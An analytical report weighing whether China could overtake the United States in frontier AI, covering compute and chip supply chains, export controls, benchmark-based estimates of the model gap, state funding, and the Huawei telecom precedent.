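# Whether China could overtake the United States in AI, and what Huawei's rise in telecoms suggests

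## What overtaking would mean, and where the two countries stand

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have so far built the most capable general AI models, known as frontier models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai follow some months behind, with fewer and weaker chips, because the US government restricts what they can buy. Some people think Chinese companies could take the lead anyway, and they often point to Huawei, a Chinese company that grew from a minor supplier of telecom equipment around 2000 to the largest in the world by 2020. Skeptics usually point to chips, which China cannot yet make as well as Taiwan makes them for American firms.

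### Four meanings of overtaking

"Overtaking" could mean that China has the best model, has the most compute (the computing capacity used to train and run AI models), uses AI most widely, or supplies most of the AI the rest of the world uses. In *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026), AI policy researcher Lennart Heim says that the United States is ahead on most metrics, but that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have."

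The United States has a large lead in compute. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a committee of Congress in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI investors, planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. The American companies' average annual spending would be about nine times Alibaba's. Putting AI into wide use is a separate race, in which China's factories matter more. Chan says Chinese policymakers care less about human-level general AI than about getting AI into manufacturing, health care and government services.

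Who supplies the world depends on what one counts. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads, according to Chan. Money flows the other way. Ostrovsky reports that OpenAI's annual revenue had passed $20 billion by late 2025, when Alibaba's whole cloud division, most of which has nothing to do with its AI models, was taking in $22 billion a year. Z.ai earned $105 million in all of 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's AI testing body.)

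A company can come near the front on quality and spread its model worldwide while lacking the compute to serve its own customers. In July 2026, Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones on several tests, and three days later stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company still planned to publish the model's weights so that anyone with enough chips could run it.

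This report is mainly about which country has the best model. New abilities appear first in the best models, and a country whose models are best at programming and research can use them to build the next ones. The report discusses compute, adoption and supply where they help or hinder a country's efforts to build the best model.

### What a frontier model needs

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion of them. Developers first train the network to predict the next fragment of text across trillions of fragments, and after each batch the software adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Then they give the model tasks such as fixing a program or solving an equation, and reward the attempts that succeed. Once the model is on sale, each answer also takes computing, and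 for a popular model the total can exceed what training took.

All this takes chips, fast memory beside them, and electricity to run and cool them. It takes engineers who can keep thousands of chips working on one calculation for weeks, and money to pay for failed attempts as well as the model that is released. It also takes data, which consists of text from the web, work by paid experts, and in some cases the outputs of a stronger model. Training on those outputs is called distillation.

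### From lithography machine to data centre

The chain begins in the Netherlands with lithography machines, which project the pattern of a circuit onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. The finer the pattern, the more transistors fit on a chip. The industry names each generation of manufacturing, or process node, in nanometres, and a smaller number means denser transistors. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells machines that use it. China is not allowed to buy them, so its chipmakers use older deep ultraviolet machines and expose the same layer several times to make fine patterns. Chan notes that this ruins more chips and raises the cost of each.

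Foundries are factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and China's main one is SMIC. A foundry's yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts SMIC's reported yield on the 7-nanometre node at below 50 percent, compared with 90 percent for TSMC. TSMC would therefore get nearly twice as many working chips from the same number of wafers.

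Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes them. Huawei designs the main Chinese alternative, the Ascend series, and relies mostly on SMIC to make it. Analysts compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, named after a chip Nvidia released in 2022. Blablová and Rahman put the H100 at 989 trillion operations a second at the usual precision and Huawei's Ascend 910C at 752 trillion, so one 910C is worth 0.76 of an H100. Nvidia's B200, released in the same year as the 910C, is worth about 2.3. These ratios are based on rated performance, but in DeepSeek's tests the 910C reached about 60 percent of an H100's performance.

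Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI statistics, estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That would take 2,000 H100s about 85 days if they ran at 40 percent of their rated speed. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is eleven times as large.

H100-equivalents don't measure memory, which matters almost as much. A processor can only work as fast as data reaches it, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron make nearly all of it. The B200 can move 8 terabytes a second between memory and processor, and the Ascend 910C about 3.2. Memory capacity also matters. At one byte per parameter, just storing Kimi K3 takes the memory of 15 B200s or 22 Ascend 910Cs.

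No single chip is big enough, so AI also depends on the links between chips and the software that runs them. Nvidia is strong in both. Its programming system, CUDA, had a twelve-year start on Huawei's equivalent, CANN, which developers describe as unstable and badly documented, according to Blablová and Rahman. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384, but uses more electricity for the same work. The last step is the data centre, which needs land, cooling and above all power, and is where China depends least on others.

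Washington uses export controls to exploit its own and its allies' hold on the earlier links in the chain. During Donald Trump's first term, the US government stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips and kept ASML's EUV machines out of China. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which kept it just under the limits. In October 2023 the administration tightened the limits to cover the H800, and Nvidia brought out the weaker H20. In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking machine. It also added 140 organisations to its Entity List, which means nobody may supply them with controlled US technology without a licence. Washington has since loosened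 some of these rules and tightened others, most recently in November 2026.

### The gap in months

Despite the controls, the best Chinese model on December 3, 2026 was only about three months behind the best American models on public sale, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka took the top open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and run, and checked when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. The top open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. By December the leader was Claude Fable 5.2, at 368.

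The number was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Paying customers could use the model from October 23 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and using that date instead gives 52 days. Raschka was also measuring open-weight models from any country. The lag for open models is currently almost the same as the lag for Chinese models, because the strongest Chinese developers publish their weights and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

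A lag of this kind measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes it from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach where the leader is now. The forward gap matters more for overtaking, but it has to be forecast. In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview around March 2027, eleven months after its announcement in April 2026. That now looks too slow, because by late October Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, and scaling01 rated Fable 5.1's predecessor about level with Mythos Preview. However, this comparison relies on two different indices, and results vary a good deal between indices.

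The estimated American lead over Kimi K3 depends on the test used. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the lead, citing a test of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, scaling01 found a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind.

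Epoch AI's index and CAISI's both use a statistical method from exam scoring. Each model has an unknown ability θ and each task an unknown difficulty δ, and in CAISI's version the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). Both indexes estimate the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together, so a hard test gives more information about strong models than an easy test does. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) gave the model 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, on a scale where 200 points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

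CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own benchmarks, the standard tests it chose to report, implied about two. CAISI's individual results go some way to explaining the difference:

| Test | Access to the tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | public | 97% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | public | 90% | 96% |
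| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | public | 74% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | public | 32% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | restricted | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | non-public | 44% | 78% |

Both models score near the maximum on the mathematics test, so it barely distinguishes them. Public questions can also leak into training data, and a developer who knows which tests buyers look at can train for them. Both happen in America too, but they help a follower more, since the leader has already shown which scores to aim for. The hacking test is public, yet it has the widest gap in the table (CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the tasks), so leakage cannot fully explain why the gap varies between tests. A developer's choice of what to work on and what to publish probably matters as much. DeepSeek did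 not feature the hacking test in its own report. Moonshot's launch material for Kimi K3 had 35 benchmarks, and scaling01 points out that none covered cybersecurity or work with very long documents.

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so some suspicion of its numbers is fair. But it committed to its tests before seeing the results, and others have found the same pattern. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pooled 17 benchmarks and put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The pattern appeared again in June 2026 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 42 percent on PortBench and Opus 4.8 at 61 percent, and judged GLM-5.2's overall ability similar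 to that of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

Cybersecurity is the field where outside testers have looked hardest, because open weights put hacking ability in anyone's hands. Barry, in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, reached that figure for Epoch AI in October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model; Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The British government's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

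It is harder to say whether the overall gap is closing. According to Epoch AI's index, every frontier model from 2023 to the start of 2026 was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. For open-weight models, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The sources also disagree about when the gap was smallest. The LessWrong post puts that point around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, but Raschka puts R1 130 days behind, twice the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro at release. Three months is a fair figure for public tests at the end of 2026, and about six is a better guess for work that developers could not prepare their models for. Neither lag is small in a field moving this fast. If the length of software task that models can complete doubles every four months, as scaling01 estimates,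 a model three months behind can complete tasks about 60 percent as long as the leader's, and one six months behind about 35 percent.

All these figures count from when the public, or at least an outside tester, could first use the American model, but American companies have had stronger models before then. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026. The company announced it on April 7 but gave it only to selected organisations. The public got a model of about the same ability, Claude Fable 5, on June 9. An estimate based on public releases would miss those three and a half months. The withheld model did show greater ability on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57 percent, GPT-5.5 at 41 percent and GLM-5.2 at 21 percent.

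Chinese developers also finish their models before they release them, so the true gap exceeds the public one only by the difference between the American and Chinese delays. The American delay is probably longer, though nobody outside the companies can measure the difference. scaling01 thinks American companies' longer safety testing could account for about a month of it, and those companies have also had legal reasons to hold back models with strong hacking abilities.

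## The case that China will take the lead

Few people argue that Chinese companies build the best models today. Those who expect China to take the lead think that the contest will come to depend less on what American companies are good at and more on what China is good at. Different people defend different parts of this argument. At full strength it runs as follows:

1. Progress in AI will come to depend on physical build-out: data centres, power, chips, and the machines that AI controls.
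2. China builds faster and more cheaply than the United States.
3. The Chinese state will back an industry it considers strategic for decades, including through losses that would drive private investors away.
4. When Washington denies China foreign technology, Chinese suppliers get a large home market to themselves, and they use the revenue to improve.
5. Followers learn cheaply from leaders, who have already paid to find out what works.

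If all this is true, the gap closes and then reverses.

### Jensen Huang's prediction

The best-known statement of this view came from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who told the Financial Times on November 5, 2025, at the newspaper's conference in London, that "China is going to win the AI race." According to Slashdot's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Says China 'Will Win' AI Race With US* (2025), he said "cynicism" was holding the West back and that American states were considering rules that could result in "50 new regulations." He also said that "power is free" in China, where energy subsidies made it affordable for local companies to run Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's.

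Huang softened this claim within hours. In a statement later that day, he said China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI" and called it vital that America win (Axios, *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"*, 2025). Two days later in Taiwan, he said he had only meant to point out China's prowess (Wu, *Nvidia CEO says no plans to ship 'anything' to China in standoff*). A week before the interview, he had told an audience in Washington that America could lose the race but was "well ahead today." In his latest formal statement, given to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, he said that America must win but did not forecast that China would (Huang, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

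Nvidia has a large financial interest in this debate. Huang has valued the Chinese market at $50 billion, growing by 50 percent a year, and *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China to 0%* (Ma, 2025) reports his complaint that the company had lost all of it. Nvidia wants export controls loosened, and they look pointless if China is going to win anyway. That is a good reason to give Huang's forecast little weight, but his reasons for it can still be right.

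The argument about electricity is weaker than it sounds. A week after Huang's remarks, King's College London published a debate on them, *Will China win the AI race?* (Starrs and Slabaugh, 2025). Sean Starrs of King's argued that China would not win, and accused Huang of "self-interested alarmism." He pointed out that Chinese AI chips are slower than Nvidia's best and use more energy, so China needs a lot more electricity to do the same work. Cheap power therefore partly offsets the disadvantage of worse chips. Starrs also said that American companies' energy bills are negligible compared with what they invest in infrastructure.

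### Building fast, with the state behind it

Nolan (2025), in *Is China about to win the AI race?*, argued that if the race comes down to building and powering huge data centres, rather than finding better algorithms, China has a significant advantage because its government can get large projects finished quickly. American companies face strained grids and a patchwork of regulators. Microsoft had recently disclosed that some of its AI chips were sitting in inventory because it couldn't find enough power for them. *Nvidia warns US may lose AI race as China surges ahead* (Liu, 2025) reports that Huang made a similar argument in December 2025, contrasting China's strength in infrastructure and energy with the American lead in chip design.

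Whether China leads in infrastructure depends on whether the term includes chips. Capri (2026), in *The AI race isn't about models, it's about infrastructure*, accepts that infrastructure matters more than models but concludes that the United States is far ahead. A data centre with plenty of power but few chips can do little computing. David Feith, in a June 2026 piece for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that American production of AI chips in 2026 would equal 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300s, while Huawei's would equal between 62,000 and 160,000. China's speed at building would matter much more if power became scarcer than chips. Microsoft's unused chips suggest that this has already happened in parts of America, but in China chips are still scarcer than power.

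Build-out could also help China by supplying data. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes a future in which AI moves into robots, vehicles and other connected devices. In that future, developers train better models on the data these devices collect, and China gets much of the benefit because it dominates the manufacture of such devices. This could well give China the lead in robotics. It is less clear that data from factory floors would help a model write software or do research, the abilities that matter most for building the next model.

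Greg Slabaugh of Queen Mary University of London, who answered "yes" in the King's debate, made the fullest argument from state backing. He noted that in 2017 the Chinese government adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. It has since launched a venture capital fund worth about $138 billion for AI, chips, quantum computing and similar fields. Provincial governments and state-owned companies run many more funds that invest alongside private firms. Slabaugh thinks this coordinated finance can take technologies "from lab to market at speed," which a more fragmented Western system struggles to match.

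The Chinese state has funded its chip industry for more than a decade. *Semiconductors*, from the German China-research institute MERICS, puts investment through the state-led "Big Fund" at more than 686 billion yuan (€87.5 billion) since 2014, on top of local support and private money. Four American companies planned to spend far more, $650 billion, in 2026 alone, and Slabaugh himself puts American private investment in AI at about 12 times China's. But state money would matter more if private money ran short, because American companies would have to cut back while the Chinese government could keep paying. According to Wu, some Wall Street investors already feared in late 2025 that AI would not earn back what companies were spending on it.

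### A home market without Nvidia

When Chinese companies could buy whatever Nvidia made, they had little reason to put up with Huawei's weaker chips and unreliable software. Now that many of them have no choice, their orders help pay for Huawei's next chip, and their engineers find the faults in its software. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made this argument in remarks he prepared for two House committees on December 1, 2026. He said that without American competition, Huawei could use a protected Chinese market to expand its scale, technologies and standards. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) quotes him comparing this to Huawei's rise in telecoms: "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G."

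Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, told an interviewer that the company wouldn't have come up with its new chip architecture, LogicFolding, if the United States hadn't forced it to. He thanked the Americans for enabling China's "semiconductor industry chain to truly grow," according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for supercharging China's semiconductor industry*. US sanctions on Huawei began in May 2019, when the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List. Huawei's engineers have developed hundreds of chips since then, according to TechRadar's *Huawei's chairman officially thanks the US government*. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made a similar argument in October 2025, saying that export controls had helped Huawei and hurt American firms, according to its *Huawei Chairman Thanks US Sanctions for Fueling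 China's Chip Breakthroughs* (2026).

Xu has an interest too, since a company under sanctions gains if Washington decides that sanctions backfire. Chinese state media promote the same conclusion. *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes experts who say that further curbs could prompt more homegrown innovation. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, sounded more modest in June 2025. According to China Daily, he said that the US overstated Huawei's achievements and that Huawei's chips were "still one generation behind in single-chip performance." Xu's claim is also narrower than people sometimes make it. He said that China's chip industry had grown, and it could grow a great deal while staying behind.

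Huang's version has a different problem, because Beijing also protects the market. In November 2025 Nvidia had American permission to sell its H20 chip in China, but the Chinese government had told companies to buy domestic chips instead. In 2026 Washington licensed sales of the stronger H200, but Chinese restrictions kept Nvidia from selling as many H200s as its licences allowed. The ones it shipped to Chinese customers brought in less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 26. In November, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), Nvidia announced that it was no longer shipping the H200 to China. Huawei would probably have a protected market even if Washington lifted every restriction, so this part of the case for China doesn't depend much on American policy. Huang's case for selling depends more on that policy,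 because it assumes that China would buy the chips if Washington allowed the sales.

Protection guarantees Huawei buyers, but Chinese companies are already short of chips, so Huawei isn't limited by a lack of buyers. Guaranteed orders may still help in the long run by giving SMIC and Chinese toolmakers the money and practice they need to raise output.

In the meantime, denying China advanced chips slows the Chinese companies that build models, though enforcement has been incomplete so far. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China anyway. On November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that within a week Tencent and Alibaba were warning of delays and possible cuts to their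 expansion plans, and China was pushing harder for self-reliance. The restrictions hurt Chinese model developers immediately, but Chinese chipmakers need years to turn extra orders into better chips. The argument that denial will put China ahead therefore depends on the eventual gain in chips outweighing what the developers lose in the meantime.

### Catching up and passing

The premise about followers has the best evidence of the five. Nolan describes DeepSeek as a company that may not invent something first but can produce it faster and more cheaply without giving up performance. A follower knows which methods work, so it can skip most of the leader's failed experiments, and it can distil the leader's models. This lets it charge less. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (August 2026) reported that the top American systems were still more capable but that Chinese labs were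 increasingly winning customers on cost.

However, a follower can only learn by copying from someone who is ahead. Suppose American developers make one month of progress each month, Chinese developers working alone would make half as much, and copying closes a sixth of the remaining gap each month. The gap settles at three months, because copying then makes up the half-month that Chinese developers would otherwise lose. If copying became twice as effective, the gap would settle at a month and a half.

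In general, if *a* is the American rate of progress, *c* the Chinese rate without copying, and *k* the share of the gap that copying closes each month, the gap settles at (*a* − *c*)/*k*. The numbers above are invented, but the formula shows why a shrinking gap is poor evidence that China will pass. Better copying raises *k*, which brings the gap closer to zero but never below it. China passes only if *c* exceeds *a*, meaning that its developers would progress faster than the Americans even without copying. American companies would then start copying them, which would be easy as long as Chinese developers published their weights.

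The ease of learning from the leader therefore supports only the claim that China will catch up. The protected home market adds little by itself. It can give China a good substitute for Nvidia's chips, but Chinese developers would need better chips than American developers have, or more of them, to move faster. Fast building and decades of state money could in principle let China advance faster than America, if China first solves its chip shortage.

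Most of the people cited in this debate claim only that China is catching up. *China narrows America's AI lead as Huawei expands its global tech footprint* (Compton, 2026) reported a warning on August 4, 2026 from Keith Krach, a former State Department official who led the Clean Network, a campaign to keep Huawei out of other countries' telecom networks. *Trump bans cheap Chinese robots as US AI strategy expands* quotes him telling Fox Business, "America is still ahead, but we are not comfortably ahead." Krach thinks China has gained ground in patents, research, robotics, industrial deployment and cheap open models, while America leads in private investment, advanced chips, cloud infrastructure, universities and entrepreneurial talent. He too has something to promote, since he chairs the Krach Institute, whose summary of the interview, *Winning the AI Race Requires a Trusted Full-Stack Ecosystem*,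 presents the lessons of the Clean Network as the answer.

Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under Joe Biden, also described a tight race in October 2026 but put America about six months ahead, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Slabaugh goes further and sees a "real prospect" of China becoming the leading force in AI if current trends continue. His evidence includes a leading computer vision conference in October 2025, where half of all authors came from Chinese institutions and 17 percent of papers came from the United States. But he calls that measure simplistic and grants that America still leads in foundational models. Only Huang said outright that China would win, and he took it back the same day.

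### What should happen by 2028 and 2035

Beijing has a target of 2030, but none of these people has said when China will overtake the United States. If their premises are right, then by the end of 2028 the Chinese lag on tests that developers could not prepare for should have fallen from about six months to two months or less, and a Chinese company should have been first with at least one important ability. Huawei's yearly output of AI computing capacity should have reached at least 10 percent of America's, up from 1 to 2 percent in 2026 on the estimate Feith cites. These thresholds are rough. But if the lag is still six months in 2028 and Huawei is still making a few percent of what America makes, the home market will have helped China much less than Huang and Xu suggest, and China will look far from overtaking.

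Beijing's own targets are a less useful test. The government wants AI agents, devices and applications to reach 70 percent penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Goujon and colleagues call these targets vague and hard to quantify. The targets also measure adoption, which could be very high even if China's models were second best.

If this case is right, China should have overtaken the United States by 2035. A Chinese model should have held first place for a year or more on tests that its developer could not prepare for, and China should be making about as much AI computing capacity as the United States and its allies. Goujon and colleagues add other signs in a scenario called "Game Over," in which China has chipmaking machines as good as today's EUV machines, Washington has rolled back its main export controls, and Chinese companies have won most of the contracts for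 6G mobile networks in poorer and middle-income countries. The scenario is a thought experiment, and their other one ends with the United States and its allies ahead. "Game Over" is also mostly about markets. In it, China becomes the cheap and reliable supplier of networks, devices and AI services to much of the world, which could happen even if the best model were still American.

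## The case that the United States will keep the lead

People who expect the United States to keep its lead think that compute, more than talent or data, determines who builds the best model, and that American companies spend several times as much on it as Chinese ones. The United States and its allies also control the parts of the chip chain that are hardest to copy: EUV machines, TSMC's factories and most high-bandwidth memory. And more compute lets a company test more ideas, which makes its next model better, so a lead in compute carries over from one model to the next. If all this is true, Chinese companies can follow American ones closely but can't overtake them.

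### "Why America wins"

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, made this case in its 2025 essay *Why America Wins*, arguing that "in the end, it all comes down to compute." The group was responding to the many readers who thought its earlier scenario, AI 2027, underrated China. In that scenario, China stays three to six months behind through 2028.

It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, China about 15 percent and everyone else 10 percent. It expected these shares to last through 2027, even with smuggling and growing Chinese production. It also estimated that sanctions made compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, and cited reports that they were spending about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025. At those prices, Chinese companies would be adding less than a sixth as much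 compute as American companies. The United States already had five times as much as China, so these figures imply that its lead would slowly grow, although the group expected it to stay the same.

The lead is only three to six months, despite five times the compute, because no single American company has all of that compute. The group put Google at about 15 percent of the world total, OpenAI at 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek at barely 1 percent. In the scenario, China gathers two-thirds of its compute into one national project, giving it 10 percent of the world total. The leading American project has 15 to 20 percent, 1.5 to 2 times as much.

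Such a ratio can be roughly converted into months. If leading developers' compute grows *g*-fold each year, a company with *R* times its rival's compute is 12 × ln *R* / ln *g* months ahead. Li Guangmi, who moderated a panel of Chinese AI leaders in January 2026, put *g* at about ten, according to the translated transcript in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. At that rate, a company with 1.5 to 2 times its rival's compute is two to four months ahead, and one with five times as much is about eight months ahead. If *g* is four, the leads are about four to six months and about 14 months, respectively. This estimate ignores differences in method and any copying, but it fits the group's forecast fairly well.

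The group also disagreed with people who expect Chinese talent to make up for a shortage of chips. It said that methods leak quickly between companies, that American companies are probably ahead on methods anyway, and that testing new ideas takes compute. In its model of AI research, having 1,000 times as many researchers speeds up progress only 25-fold, so it thought a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times would make little difference.

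The group in effect treats talent as nearly irrelevant, which goes too far. If progress depends on the number of researchers raised to a fixed power, the 25-fold figure implies a power of about 0.47, and four times as many researchers would make progress about 1.9 times as fast. If compute is raised to the remaining power of 0.53, a fivefold lead in compute would make progress about 2.4 times as fast, so the United States would still be ahead, but not by much.

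### The estimates against 2026 figures

China's share of the world's AI compute now looks smaller than 15 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, and that their share was falling. Google alone owned about a quarter. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

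The estimates differ partly because the AI Futures Project included smuggled chips, while Epoch AI left out both those and the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's numbers imply that Chinese companies owned roughly a million H100-equivalents. Nanos, Patel and Sherman think 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips reached China, which would add about a million more if they were H100s drawing 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling. That would bring China's share to about 10 percent.

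Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI's database to put China's share of AI computing power at 11 percent, and assumes it will reach 15 percent by 2031. It measures chips by their power draw, which gives inefficient chips more weight. Its figure of 10 percent for the rest of the world is harder to check, because Epoch AI's 24 percent for everyone outside China and the five big American companies includes smaller American owners such as xAI.

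The 60 percent cost penalty is the least certain of the three estimates. SMIC's low yields suggest a large penalty, and the AI Futures Project noted that Huawei's CloudMatrix system needs about twice the wafer and memory area of Nvidia's for the same performance. But Blablová and Rahman found that Huawei's 910B, at about $16,000, offered as much processing power per dollar as the H100 at its original price of $44,000. Land, construction and cooling are also cheaper in China, according to *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*, Crowdfund Insider's summary of a Moody's report. The penalty has probably risen since the estimate, because Chinese companies have lost most of their legal access to Nvidia's chips.

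Moody's expects six American companies to spend more than $785 billion in 2026, about 5.6 times the roughly $140 billion it expects leading Chinese technology companies to spend, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms' AI spending to trail US peers* (2026). The Chinese companies spent $65 billion in 2025. For 2027, Moody's expects nearly $1 trillion in American spending and $165 billion in Chinese spending, a ratio of about six to one.

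Individual companies' figures give a similar answer:

| Companies | Capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | up to $725 billion, full year |
| ByteDance | up to $70 billion, full year |
| Tencent | 166.2 billion yuan (about $25 billion), January to September |
| Alibaba | 118.2 billion yuan (about $17 billion), April to September |

The American total and the figure ByteDance was still considering come from 鞭牛士's report on a loan to ByteDance, *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026). Tencent's figure comes from 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026), and Alibaba's from 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026). If Tencent spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third and Alibaba keeps up its pace, the three Chinese companies will spend about $140 billion in the year, and the four American companies will outspend them about five to one.

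These totals include land, offices and other things besides AI chips, so they aren't directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's ratio. But if Chinese companies still pay 60 percent more for compute, American companies are adding roughly eight or nine times as much compute as Chinese companies are.

New American rules could widen the gap. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips abroad. Chip sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion now face extra licensing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). One of the five is Brazil, where ByteDance is building a $40 billion data-centre complex.

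### Doubts inside Chinese companies

Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. He gave the estimate on January 10, 2026, at AGI-Next, a conference in Beijing, and called it "already very optimistic." He thought American compute might be ten to a hundred times China's. He said American companies put a huge amount of their compute into next-generation research, while his team used most of its compute to serve customers.

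Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), said in a talk that the gap might still be widening. He said that Chinese open models could make people feel that China had pulled ahead, but that most American models were closed.

eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) attributed odds below 20 percent to researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and start-ups as a group. In ChinaTalk's abridged transcript, only Lin gives a number, and Yao Shunyu of Tencent, who used to work at OpenAI, calls the probability "actually quite high." Yao's optimism had conditions, though. He said China needed to solve its lithography and chip software problems, develop a stronger market for business software, and find more people willing to take risks on unproven ideas.

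Executives were still cautious in November. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told his AI staff that the company could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would match the frontier in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest, according to 虎嗅网's *张一鸣2800亿重仓* (2026). Tencent warned of delays after the new chip restrictions, but its president, Martin Lau, expected Chinese suppliers to catch up eventually and said they could already support running its finished models, according to 第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026).

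I give these doubts more weight than Jensen Huang's prediction that China will win, since people who sell models gain little by calling their rivals' models better. But they have some reason to stress the chip shortage, and Li ended the panel by calling for more capital and compute.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

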